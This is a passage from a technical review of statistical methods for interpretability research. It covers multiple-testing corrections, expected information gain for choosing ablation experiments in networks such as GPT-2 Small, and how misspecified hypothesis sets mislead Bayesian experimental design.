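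The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. By the fixed-sample formula, a margin of ±0.05 for all 144 heads together takes 1,732 runs per head instead of 738. For the 10,440 single and double ablations, it takes 2,589 runs each. The number of runs per candidate grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Researchers can also stop measuring candidates whose bounds rule them out, as MechaRule does with groups of neurons.

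When a sweep covers thousands of features, it is often enough to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. This is easy with the gambler's money because it is an e-value. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) uses that term for a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect, as is true of money in a fair game. A procedure called e-BH sorts the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(\alpha k)$, where $\alpha$ is now the permitted false discovery rate, and reports the top $k$. It limits the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another, and whenever the researcher stops.

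In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera applied this to 89 candidate features in GPT-2 Small, testing whether each was necessary for the model's behaviour on the Mary and John task. Six features passed at a false discovery rate of 5%, so each must have had an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. A rival method, which compares features with artificial copies, found none in the same data.

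Bayesian inference is also often thought to need no correction for selection. Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, describes how classical statistics adjusts for choosing what to report after seeing the data, while the Bayesian posterior does not change. Kristensen and Parner cite several analyses that trace this to priors in which the candidates are independent. With a prior that treats the heads as related, 143 heads scoring near 0.30 would pull the estimate for the best one from 0.35 towards 0.30.

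### Estimation without identification

Asiaee states that CIF solves an estimation problem but not the identification problem. It shows how well a given explanation scores on a given population of interventions, but not whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure. For example, if swaps along the direction of the parasite feature in the verb-agreement model changed the verb as predicted every time, CIF would certify the false gender account at 0.95 fidelity in 125 runs.

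## Whether informed selection beats random selection

Expected information gain (EIG) is worth computing only if choosing experiments by EIG identifies a mechanism with less total computation than choosing them at random. Nobody appears to have tested this on a language model's internals. ShaplEIG computes EIG, but its published tests don't involve a network's components. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) lists choosing interventions by their expected information value as an open problem.

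The closest comparison so far is the audit of digit networks by Khanzadeh and colleagues, where most of the saving over random selection came from skipping useless interventions. Their rule minimised cost instead of maximising information.

The rest of the evidence is about systems that differ from a language model or about selection rules that differ from EIG.

### How interventions orient a causal graph

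Researchers have compared informed and random selection most often in active causal discovery. They start with a set of variables, such as the levels of several proteins in a cell, and try to draw an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. The usual methods assume the arrows never form a loop.

Observation alone often can't determine which way a causal arrow points. Suppose X, Y and Z are all correlated, but X and Z are independent for any fixed value of Y. Three graphs fit: X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z. The fourth arrangement, X → Y ← Z, doesn't fit because it makes X and Z independent until Y is fixed. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, explain that graphs like these three are Markov equivalent, so observations can't distinguish them without further assumptions.

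An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, which cuts the arrows leading into it. Anything that still responds must lie downstream.

| True graph | Set X | Set Y | Set Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y and Z change | Z changes | nothing changes |
| X ← Y → Z | nothing changes | X and Z change | nothing changes |
| X ← Y ← Z | nothing changes | X changes | X and Y change |

With equal priors and enough data to detect every change, setting Y has an expected information gain of 1.585 bits and always identifies the graph. Setting X or Z has an expected information gain of 0.918 bits. An experimenter who picks variables at random, without repeats, needs 1.44 experiments on average instead of 1. Informed selection saves about 31% of the experiments in this case, which is the most any method could save because at least one experiment is always needed.

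### Gains in simulation, and a failure on real data

Zemplenyi and Miller (2021), in *Bayesian optimal experimental design for inferring causal structure*, give an approximation to EIG that takes little computation because it avoids simulating data and recomputing the posterior for every candidate experiment. They draw a large sample of graphs from the current posterior. For each possible intervention, they group together the graphs that the intervention could not distinguish, then compute the entropy of the distribution of graphs across groups. This entropy is the outcome form of EIG without its noise term. Dropping that term is reasonable if each experiment has enough repeats.

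In 50 simulations on a network of ten binary variables, all five versions of the criterion did better than random selection and reached a given accuracy with far fewer interventions. Each simulation started from 1,000 observations and added six interventions with 1,000 samples each.

The advantage was smaller or shorter-lived on other networks. On an eight-variable network about lung disease, informed and random selection did equally well after the first intervention. Random selection then fell behind but caught up once both methods had intervened on all eight variables, since by then they had the same data. On a tree-shaped network, every method was, on average, within one edge of the true graph by the third experiment.

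On real data, no method did particularly well. The data covered 11 signalling proteins in human immune cells, with 1,800 observations and 3,600 samples from interventions on five of the proteins. The estimated network at first moved further from the one biologists accept. Zemplenyi and Miller then tried all 120 orders of the five interventions, and even the best order made the estimate worse at first. When they simulated data from the accepted network instead, their method came within one edge of it by the fourth experiment. They suspect that the real network contains a loop and that the interventions changed what the proteins do rather than how much of each there is. Their model allows for neither, and a better order of experiments can't correct for that.

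Tigas, Annadani and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions, Where and How?*, scaled the approach up to 50 variables and also chose the value to set each variable to. They estimated the outcome form of EIG from sampled graphs and searched for the value with the highest EIG. On simulated networks with nonlinear effects and about one arrow per variable, their method recovered the causal relations faster than random selection, averaged over 100 runs.

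The choice of value made a clear difference. Searching for the best value beat setting every variable to 0, which beat drawing values from the variable's normal range. Tigas and colleagues suggest that normal values are less informative because the model is already fairly certain about their effects. If the same is true of language models, resample ablation, which uses only activations the network really produces, may sacrifice some information for realism.

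They also simulated gene networks from bacteria and yeast, with 50 genes and batches of ten knockouts. A knockout always fixed the gene's value at 0, so the method could choose only which gene to knock out. It did significantly better than random selection on the two bacterial networks, but random selection remained competitive overall. These results come from only six runs per network.

### Information about the wrong question

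A researcher who wants to know the effect of one particular intervention doesn't need the whole graph, so Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*, maximise the expected information gain (EIG) about a stated question. They train a neural network on simulated systems to plan the whole series of experiments in advance, so choosing the next one takes almost no time.

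In their six-variable example, the question is what happens to $X_5$ and $X_6$ when $X_3$ is set to 10. Maximising information about the whole model favours interventions on $X_1$ and $X_2$, while maximising information about the answer favours interventions on $X_3$ and $X_2$.

They compared the two aims with random selection on ten-variable systems, over ten rounds of experiments. When all effects were linear, choosing experiments to learn the graph answered the question about as well as choosing them to answer it directly. When effects were nonlinear, choosing them to answer the question worked much better. On a simulated bacterial gene network with ten genes, the policies performed similarly for the first three rounds, after which the question-directed one did better. The policy trained to learn the graph learned it better than random selection did but ended with less information about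 the question.

This comparison somewhat favours the winning policy, because Zhang and colleagues scored the policies by estimated information about the question, which that policy was trained to maximise. The graph-learning tests are more independent, since they also count wrong and missing arrows. With 20 or 30 variables, the method generally matched or beat random selection and the method of Tigas and colleagues on these measures too.

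### What carries over to known wiring

In a transformer, every connection runs from an earlier component to a later one, and the weights specify all of them. The order of the layers would rule out two of the three graphs in the table without an experiment. The savings reported in active causal discovery come largely from working out which way the arrows point, so they don't predict how much a researcher would save when looking for a circuit.

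Circuit researchers instead want to know which of the 32,000 connections a behaviour uses and how the components combine. The formula for EIG is the same, but the methods above would need changes. Zemplenyi and Miller's method can handle fewer than 25 variables, and GPT-2 Small has 144 heads. Tigas and colleagues assume that each experiment changes one variable, but changing one at a time isn't enough to find an OR gate if the researcher records only the output.

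Causal discovery experiments measure every variable after each intervention, whereas a patching sweep usually measures only the logits. A researcher who also saved the activations of later components could learn more from the same run with little extra computation, provided the hypotheses predict those activations.

The findings about values, questions and misspecified models don't depend on unknown arrows, so they are more likely to apply to language models.

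### A network that experiments on itself

Tomaszewski compared informed with random selection on the components of an artificial network, though the informed rule was not EIG. The network had 24 components whose roles he had fixed in advance. Three were critical. Six components formed redundant pairs, in which either member was enough, and another six formed complementary pairs, in which both were needed. The rest were replaceable, weak, useless or spares.

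A learning program that didn't know these roles disabled each component in turn, then some of the 276 pairs. It used the results to predict the damage from disabling pairs it hadn't tested. Tomaszewski calls this self-interventional learning because the results are meant to give the system a model of itself rather than inform an outside analyst.

He varied the number of pairs from 4 to 56 and chose them either in random order or by ranking them with a fixed score. The score gave 40% of its weight to similar connections, 25% to correlated activations, 20% to the sum of the two single effects and 15% to chance. He did not adjust either order as results came in.

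With random pairs, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 over 30 networks. The informed order had a larger error on average across the range of budgets, and it was often worse when the budget was small. Tomaszewski suggests that favouring promising pairs gave the program an unrepresentative sample to learn from. The score's 20% weight on single effects may also have hurt, because the members of a redundant pair have small effects individually, so the weight moves such pairs down the list.

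How success is measured also matters. Most pairs in this network hardly interact, so testing them teaches little. In a related experiment on 20 networks, adding the two single effects predicted untested pairs with an error of 0.0039, compared with 0.0268 for the program that had tested 56 pairs. On a few pairs selected because they did interact, addition had a larger error than that program (0.0538 compared with 0.0278), but a program that had learned only from single effects had the smallest error, 0.0208. Testing pairs helped most clearly with finding the redundant ones. On a scale where 1 means that all the redundant pairs top the ranking, the program that had tested pairs scored 0.54 and addition scored 0.01, though the program almost never found the complementary pairs.

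The predictions were also useful for making decisions. In a third experiment, the program chose which of six pairs to disable so as to do the least damage. On a scale from 0 for the best pair to 1 for the worst, it averaged 0.26, compared with 0.38 for a random choice. Addition scored 0.29, which was not significantly different from the program's score. When redundancy mattered, the program was nearly perfect (0.01) and addition was poor (0.33), but in ordinary cases addition did better by 0.01 to 0.21.

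Testing EIG on this network would require assigning probabilities to the possible roles of each pair and updating them after every result. The fixed score involved neither, so its failure is evidence against that heuristic and not against EIG.

### An agent trained to find circuits

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a neural network agent by reinforcement learning to find circuits in GPT-2 Small. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges that score highest on the averaged-gradient version of attribution patching. At each step it removes a batch of up to 30 edges, removes all the outgoing edges of one component, or stops. After each removal, one run of the model measures the faithfulness $f$ of the remaining circuit. $f$ is 1 if the circuit's predictions match the intact model's and 0 if they are no better than with every edge removed.

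The reward for a step is the change in

$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\, \tau - f)$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $K$ is 3,000, $\tau$ is the target for faithfulness, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The first term rewards small circuits and the second penalises unfaithful ones.

Maximising this reward is different from maximising information. Suppose the agent is certain from past experience that an edge is irrelevant. Removing that edge earns a reward but has an EIG of 0 bits. Removing an edge with an even chance of being essential has an EIG of 1 bit, but the expected reward is negative if the penalty is large. Removals are also permanent, so the agent can't undo a risky test.

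Khadka compared the trained agent with ACDC and with a greedy search that uses only the gradient scores. The table shows four of the ten behaviours, at a required faithfulness of at least 0.9. The count of model runs for the agent excludes those used to train it.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: model runs | Gradient scores: edges | Agent: edges | Agent: model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
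| Later year | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 | 2,422 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | not reached | 290 | 2,446 |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of the ten behaviours. The agent used about 5,800 fewer runs per behaviour than ACDC on average, but training it took about 600,000 runs. It would therefore save runs overall only after about 100 behaviours, and the researcher would have to accept larger circuits. The agent's main training did not include the last two behaviours in the table. Its figures for them come after a further round of training on each behaviour, which took about 40,000 runs and cancelled the saving.

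The agent learned something that the gradient scores didn't contain. Its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-scoring edges on nine of the ten behaviours. The skill also transferred to some extent, because agents trained from scratch on a new behaviour still returned circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as the transferred agent's after more than twice as much training. These results show that a program can learn to prune circuits, but they don't measure how fast it reduces uncertainty about a mechanism.

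### Language models as experimenters

A language model could also choose the experiments. Deb and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on small causal discovery problems with 4 to 7 variables. Each model received 15 to 50 observations and could then intervene on one variable at a time and receive 10 to 25 new samples each time. The budget allowed the smallest number of interventions that could orient every edge, plus up to two extra.

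For comparison, they ran PC, a standard algorithm that infers a graph from tests of independence. They added interventions with a greedy rule that picks the variable with the most undirected edges. The table gives the F1 score for arrows, which combines the share of submitted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found.

| Method | Observations only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
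| PC, with the greedy rule for interventions | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graph | 23.6% | – |

Interventions tripled PC's score, mainly because PC leaves most edges undirected when it has only observations. The language models gained nothing. On two of the six levels of difficulty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with interventions than without them on the same problems, and Deb and colleagues think it may have revised arrows that were already correct. Giving the models tools for computing correlations and testing independence lowered their scores further, to 28.0% and 18.8%. With these tools, the models ran more tests, intervened less and submitted fewer arrows.

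A random graph scores as high as 23.6% because the graphs in these problems are dense. In the easiest problems, 5 of the 6 possible pairs of variables are connected, so a guess is often right. GPT-5.4 was no better than random guessing by this measure, and it made more errors per graph than guessing did (9.27 compared with 8.18).

These scores don't show whether the models chose poor interventions or misread the results of good ones. A researcher could find out by comparing the graphs a standard algorithm draws from the language model's interventions with those it draws from random ones. Newer models have also replaced both models tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

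### The price of choosing

Write $c$ for the cost of one experiment and $s$ for the cost of choosing it. Suppose informed selection needs $n_i$ experiments and random selection needs $n_r$. Choosing pays if

$$n_i\,(c+s) < n_r\,c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{s}{c} < \frac{n_r}{n_i} - 1$$

In the three-variable example, $n_r/n_i$ is 1.44, so the choice must cost less than 44% of an experiment.

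Tigas and colleagues report that choosing a batch of interventions took 6 to 285 seconds, depending on how they picked the values and put the batch together. The slowest version built the batch one intervention at a time. Sampling the whole batch from the EIG scores took 24 seconds and gave very similar results. All of these times are negligible compared with a biology experiment that takes a week.

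Suppose a researcher can ablate a head on 500 prompts in one minute. If choosing each experiment took 285 seconds, informed selection would save time only if random selection needed almost six times as many experiments. If choosing took 6 seconds, 1.1 times as many would be enough.

Computing EIG from a finished table of predictions is fast, but filling in the table can take a lot of computation. If a hypothesis is a proposed circuit, the only way to find out what it predicts may be to run it, which takes as much computation as running the intact model. Predicting the results of all 10,440 single and double ablations in GPT-2 Small under ten rival circuits would then take ten times as much computation as carrying out the ablations. In biology, by contrast, simulating an experiment takes far fewer resources than doing it.

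A researcher could reduce the compute needed for predictions by making them on 10 prompts and saving the full 500 for the chosen experiments. Predicting would then take a fifth of the compute needed to run every experiment. Hypotheses about algorithms require even less, because a rule such as "output the name that is not repeated" gives predictions without running the model. Khadka proposes training a separate model to predict the effect of removing edges, so that a search could evaluate most removals without running GPT-2.

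### When selection is likely to pay

If the researcher can run every experiment on the list, the order hardly matters, as in the eight-variable lung disease network. If ablating each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small one at a time took four hours, ablating all pairs at the same rate would take 12 days, and all triples about a year and a half. Selection would save almost no time on single heads in a model this small, but it could save a lot on triples, on larger models, or on experiments that need a person to read the output.

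Selection also helps more when few of the experiments are informative. If only one in ten has an EIG above 0, random draws from a long list take ten tries on average to find an informative one. If all the experiments are equally informative, selection has no advantage over random draws. Tigas and colleagues make a similar argument for sparse graphs, where most variables have few causes. Similarly, MechaRule's group tests could skip most of a full sweep because few neurons mattered.

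But a researcher needs a reasonable prior to know which experiments are likely to be useful. A bad prior doesn't always add many tests. In the earlier example of eight equally likely heads, halving the group each time finds the needed one in 3 tests. A researcher who was 90% sure of one head for no good reason would test it first and then halve the other seven, which takes 3.5 tests on average. That is still fewer than the average of 4.4 for testing single heads in random order.

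This works because each test is reliable and soon corrects the mistaken belief. The prior has more influence when the data are noisy and many graphs are possible. On a chain-shaped network of eight variables, Zemplenyi and Miller tried an existing method whose prior favours trees over chains. It did worse than random selection until the fourth experiment. The same selection rule did better with a uniform prior over graphs. The prior also affected which graph each method inferred, so the selection of experiments may explain only part of the difference.

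Attribution patching is the obvious source of a prior for circuits, but Khadka's results suggest researchers shouldn't trust its scores too much. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in the agent's circuits ranked too low to appear in a circuit of the same size built from the scores alone, and deleting these edges made the circuit less faithful for nine of the ten behaviours. He also had to leave out induction, a copying behaviour, because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges. A prior based on gradient scores like these should therefore leave a fair amount of probability on low-scoring edges, especially for behaviours that may be spread across much of the network.

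## When no hypothesis under test is true

A bad prior slows a search down, but later results can correct it, which they can't do for a set of hypotheses that leaves out the true one. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses in the set.

The argument for running the experiment with the highest expected information gain (EIG) has four premises:

1. The researcher wants to give the true hypothesis a high probability. After the experiment, the researcher states a probability for every hypothesis and scores $\log_2$ of the one stated for the truth.
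2. The list contains the true hypothesis.
3. Each hypothesis gives every outcome the right probability.
4. All experiments cost the same, and only the next one matters.

If these hold, the researcher gets the best expected score by reporting the posterior, and that score is the negative of the posterior's entropy. The expected improvement from an experiment is then the expected drop in entropy, which is EIG. Murphy (2026) gives this derivation in *Model Discovery Agent*. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) credits the justification to José Bernardo's 1979 work and notes that it assumes the outcomes come from the stated likelihood under one of the hypotheses.

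Statisticians call a list of hypotheses misspecified if none of them describes the real system correctly, either because the true mechanism is missing or because the predicted outcomes are wrong. Accounts of circuits are nearly always simplifications, so researchers who study networks should expect to work with misspecified lists.

### A third head that no hypothesis mentions

Take the two-head example again, with equal priors and no noise. The hypotheses are that A alone carries the behaviour, that B alone does, that either head suffices, and that both are needed. In truth A carries it, B plays no part, and a third head, C, takes over whenever A is missing. (Researchers have observed takeovers like this in language models.)

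| | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG at the start | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Prediction of "either suffices" | survives | survives | breaks |
| Actual result | survives | survives | survives |

The researcher ablates A alone, then B alone, and the behaviour survives both times. Of the four hypotheses, only "either suffices" predicts this, so its probability rises to 1 although it is false. The researcher cannot detect the error from the calculation, because the expected gain was 2 bits and so was the actual gain. Any other pair of results would also have fitted one of the four hypotheses, so the single ablations could not have shown that the list was incomplete.

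Ablating both heads would expose the mistake, because the behaviour survives even though all four hypotheses predict that it will break. But because they make the same prediction, this experiment has an EIG of 0 both before and after the single ablations, so a researcher who chooses experiments by EIG never runs it. Someone who wanted to remove the behaviour from the model would then delete heads A and B, and the behaviour would still be there.

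Noise makes the error harder to see. If 10% of readings are wrong, "either suffices" has a probability of 0.81 after the two single ablations, and ablating both still has an EIG of 0. Running that experiment would not change the probabilities, because survival has the same 10% chance under all four hypotheses. If the result were survival, its low probability would be the only sign of trouble.

### How the choice of experiments shapes the answer

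Suppose a less careful researcher lists only "A alone" and "B alone", when in truth either head suffices and there is no third head. Ablating either one leaves the behaviour intact, which rules out the hypothesis that names the ablated head. Without noise, the researcher therefore becomes certain of the other hypothesis after the first ablation, although it is also false. Both experiments had the same EIG, so which false hypothesis the researcher accepts depends on how they broke the tie.

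With noise, the mix of experiments decides. Let $w_e$ be the share of runs that the researcher spends on experiment $e$, and $p^*(y \mid e)$ the actual probability of outcome $y$. The distance between hypothesis $h$ and the data is

$$D(h) = \sum_e w_e \sum_y p^*(y \mid e)\, \log_2 \frac{p^*(y \mid e)}{p(y \mid h, e)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and the predicted outcomes. If the list of hypotheses is finite and the outcomes are independent, the posterior eventually settles on the hypothesis with the smallest $D(h)$, whether or not it is true. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) cites R. H. Berk (1966) for this kind of result.

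In the example, if 10% of readings are misread, a hypothesis that wrongly predicts the result of an ablation loses an average of 2.54 bits for each reading of that ablation. If the researcher spends 60 of 100 readings on ablating A and 40 on ablating B, the typical odds are $9^{16}$, or about $10^{15}$ to 1, in favour of "B alone". If the split is reversed, the typical odds are the same but in favour of "A alone".

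When none of the hypotheses under test is true, the choice of experiments determines which of them comes closest to the truth. This limits MacKay's argument that inferences should depend only on the data received. Sloman and colleagues list MacKay's 1992 paper among those that assume the true hypothesis is in the set when they present the advantages of active learning.

With richer sets of models, the posterior may not even converge on the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*. Their repair raises the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each result shifts the odds less. With a power of one half, the odds of $10^{15}$ to 1 above would shrink to about 43 million to 1. The researcher would be less overconfident but would still believe the wrong hypothesis.

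### Adding "none of these"

A researcher can give some probability to the possibility that all the hypotheses are wrong. In the earlier example with four hypotheses and a hidden third head, without noise, the researcher can add a fifth hypothesis, "none of these", with a prior of 0.1, and divide the remaining 0.9 equally among the other four. The fifth hypothesis specifies no mechanism, so the researcher can treat every outcome as equally likely under it.

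1. Each single ablation now has an EIG of 0.9 bits. The researcher runs both, and the behaviour survives each time.
2. "Either suffices" predicted both results with certainty, and "none of these" gave them a joint probability of 0.25. Their posteriors are 0.9 and 0.1.
3. For the double ablation, "either suffices" predicts a break and "none of these" gives even odds, so the predicted chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. That outcome has an entropy of 0.286 bits, of which 0.1 × 1 bit would remain if the researcher knew which hypothesis was true. The EIG is 0.186 bits.
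4. No other experiment on the list can add anything, so the researcher ablates both heads. The behaviour survives, which refutes all four original hypotheses.

Only "none of these" then remains, and every experiment has an EIG of 0 until someone writes new hypotheses. One such hypothesis is that A has a single backup, C, among the other 142 heads of GPT-2 Small. The researcher could ablate A together with half of those heads and keep halving, which would find C in at most eight tests, provided that removing so many heads doesn't break the behaviour for some other reason.

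The order of the experiments also depends on the question. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes a separate criterion, expected discriminatory information, for how well an experiment can detect that a model is wrong. Similarly, a researcher could begin by asking only whether any of the four hypotheses is true. For that question, the single ablations have an EIG of 0 at the start, because the probability of a break is 1/2 whether one of the four is true or none is. Ablating both has an EIG of 0.186 bits. A researcher who wanted to test the list before using it would therefore start by ablating both, which ordinary EIG ranks last.

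### What is arbitrary in a catch-all

The figure of 0.186 bits depends on choices that do not follow from any theory of the network. The table shows how changing one choice at a time affects the EIG of the double ablation after both single ablations have left the behaviour intact.

| Version of the catch-all | EIG of ablating both |
|---|---|
| Prior of 0.1, even odds, no noise | 0.186 bits |
| Prior of 0.01 | 0.035 bits |
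| 90% chance that ablating both breaks the behaviour | 0.034 bits |
| Ten levels of outcome instead of two | 0.035 bits |
| 10% of readings wrong | 0.062 bits |

The fourth row is the most troubling because the only change is that the researcher records more detail. Suppose the remaining behaviour falls into one of ten levels, and each of the original hypotheses predicts the exact level. The catch-all, which treats every level as equally likely, now gives each a probability of 0.1. After "either suffices" predicts correctly twice, the catch-all has a posterior of 0.004 instead of 0.1, because finer measurement makes a vague hypothesis look worse whatever the truth is.

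If 10% of readings are wrong, one result in which the behavior survives ablating both raises the probability of "none of these" only from 0.1 to 0.36. Four such results in a row, each on fresh prompts, raise it to 0.99. A greedy researcher would not run this experiment first, though, because repeating a single ablation on fresh prompts has an EIG of 0.22 bits at this point, more than three times that of ablating both.

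Even odds can also make a useless experiment look informative. In a deterministic network, repeating the ablation of A on the same prompts would give the same result, but the catch-all as written assigns even odds to the possible results of the repeat. The repeat therefore has a calculated EIG of 0.186 bits, the same as the double ablation, and the researcher has to exclude such repeats by hand.

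A catch-all can still be useful. If its prior is above 0 and its prediction differs from the others, the double ablation has some value, and in the noiseless case the researcher has nothing better left to run. But with thousands of other experiments on the list, one with a value of 0.035 bits might never rank first.

### Lines fitted to curves

The same failure occurs in ordinary statistics when a researcher fits a straight line to a curve. If the model is a line, measurements are most informative at the two ends of the range, where uncertainty about the slope has the most effect. The researcher therefore measures only there, and a line can fit those measurements perfectly. Another measurement at an end always has a higher EIG than one in the middle, where the line is furthest from the curve.

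When fitting a straight line to the curve $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1, the most informative points to measure are the two ends. Even unlimited measurements there give the line $y = x$, which has an average squared error of 1/30 over the whole range. The best possible line, $y = x - 1/6$, has an error of 1/180, one sixth as large.

Sloman and colleagues measured this effect, which they call active learning bias, in 1,000 simulated experiments with 100 measurements each. The true relationship was always quadratic. When they fitted a quadratic or cubic model, choosing measurements by EIG improved predictions faster than random sampling did, and both methods ended up equally accurate. When they fitted a line, choosing by EIG led to worse predictions than random sampling. The bias grew with the distance between the true curve and the best line.

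They found the same pattern in a simulated study of how people choose between gambles. The model assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each payoff by its probability. When the simulated people did choose that way, selecting gambles by EIG led to faster learning than selecting them at random. When they instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes human choices better, selecting by EIG ended up worse than selecting at random.

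Assuming more noise than there was removed the bias in the linear case. When Sloman and colleagues raised the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000, the two ways of sampling gave almost identical results. They then repeated the test with the measurement points that the model with less noise had selected. The improvement was nearly the same, so it came from the wider predictions and not from better measurements. Part of the improvement may reflect the scoring, which used log probability, because a standard deviation ten times as large makes the same squared error count 100 times less. A researcher who wants to know the mechanism gains little from this, because the fitted line can be just as wrong as before.

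Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, break the prediction error into parts. Write $f^*$ for the true function, $\bar f$ for the best function in the model class, $\hat f$ for the one fitted to the data, and average over the inputs on which the researcher will use the model:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

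The three terms on the right are the error that no data can remove, the error from fitting to limited or unrepresentative data, and how much those errors reinforce or offset each other. For the line fitted at the ends, the terms are 1/180, 1/36 and 0, which add up to 1/30. The last term is always 0 in linear regression, but not in general.

EIG doesn't account for any of this, so Tang and colleagues multiply it by two factors. The first is higher if adding the measurement makes the whole set resemble the inputs of interest. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, one of the ratio-free distances that Wu and colleagues proposed for comparing prior and posterior. The other is higher for inputs where the fitted model disagrees with a second model, which they train to fit the data but differ from the first model.

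The criterion with both factors gave the most accurate predictions, ahead of plain EIG and random sampling, in three simulated tasks with a misspecified model: fitting a line to a curve, locating the sources of a signal, and predicting drug levels in the body. In the last two tasks, it also selected the least representative measurements of any method, so its advantage there can't have come from choosing measurements that resemble the inputs of interest.

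The theory doesn't fully explain the improvement either. Tang and colleagues state a theorem that where the fitted model differs enough from the best one, both err in the same direction, so new data there should help. But a large difference doesn't guarantee that the errors have the same sign. If the best model predicts 1 and the fitted model predicts −10 when the truth is 0, the theorem's condition holds but the errors have opposite signs. The extra factor also improved the results for the line, where the term it targets is always 0. The experiments may still be a good reason to try the method, but the benefit probably comes from measuring where two plausible models disagree, which is close to the idea behind EIG.

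### Designing for the worst case

Another approach keeps the hypotheses but allows for errors in the probabilities attached to them. The researcher defines an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within some distance of the assumed one, and picks the experiment with the highest worst-case EIG. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, build their criterion on such sets. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the problem as a game in which the experimenter chooses a design and an opponent called nature then distorts the outcomes to make that design as uninformative as possible. Nature can apply only a fixed amount of distortion, and it applies most of it to the designs that look most informative.

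The earlier choice between two source sentences for an interchange shows the effect of this. The Alice and Bob source had the higher EIG when both miss rates were 5%, but the lower one when its own rate rose to 30%. If the researcher thinks its rate could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the cautious choice is Mary and John. That choice rules out the only source that can separate the order account from the name account.

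The result also depends on the size of the ambiguity set. If the researcher had allowed for a miss rate of at most 10%, Alice and Bob would have remained the better choice. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) say in *Optimal experimental design* that choosing this size, and relating it to what the researcher knows about the misspecification, is an open problem.

Huan and colleagues also describe a method by Overstall and McGree that uses two models. A "fitted" model defines how useful each result would be, and a separate "designer" model predicts how likely each result is. For the two heads, a researcher could use the four simple hypotheses as the fitted model and a richer model that allows for backup heads as the designer model. But if usefulness means the change in belief about the four hypotheses, ablating both heads would still be useless, because no result would change the hypotheses' relative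 probabilities.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change the updating rule by replacing the likelihood with a loss, a measure of how badly each hypothesis fits a result. They derive a matching version of EIG and report that this version can match ordinary EIG when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong. Circuit researchers already have to construct their likelihoods, so a loss may suit them at least as well. A loss still can't separate hypotheses that make the same prediction. Tang and colleagues list further recent work on robust design, including a 2025 workshop paper by Forster, Ivanova and Rainforth.

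### Predictive checks and random experiments

A predictive check tests whether the leading hypothesis predicts results well enough in absolute terms, not just better than its rivals. Suppose each reading has a 10% chance of being wrong, and every hypothesis on the list predicts that a double ablation will remove the behaviour. If the behaviour survives 9 of 10 double ablations on separate prompts, the probability of a result at least this extreme is about one in 100 million under every hypothesis. The hypotheses' relative probabilities don't change, but the researcher has strong reason to reject the whole list.

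But a check can only use experiments that someone has run. "Either suffices" passes any check on the two single ablations because it correctly predicted that the behaviour would survive each one. Neither result shows that A or B matters, however. A better test would be an experiment where the hypothesis predicts a visible change, such as ablating both A and B.

Researchers can choose some experiments at random instead of using the hypotheses to choose them all. Sloman and colleagues recommend exploratory trials of this kind.

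This works better when failures are more common. If the leading hypothesis is wrong about 5% of all experiments, 59 random ones have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The backup head is much harder to find. If no other head matters, "either suffices" is wrong about only 2 of the 10,440 single and double ablations in GPT-2 Small. The behaviour unexpectedly survives when A and B are ablated together, and unexpectedly breaks when A and C are. A researcher would need about 3,060 random ablations for an even chance of finding at least one of these two failures.

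So only some of the remedies would lead the researcher to ablate both A and B. The table is for the case where there is no noise and the behaviour has stayed intact both when A alone was ablated and when B alone was.

| Remedy | Would the researcher ablate both? | What the researcher must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all hypothesis | Yes, for 0.186 bits | Its prior and its predictions |
| EIG times other factors | No, since 0 times anything is 0 | The inputs of interest and the weights |
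| Worst-case EIG | No, since the worst case can't exceed 0 | The size of the ambiguity set |
| Check on past results | No, since the leading hypothesis passes | The pass mark |
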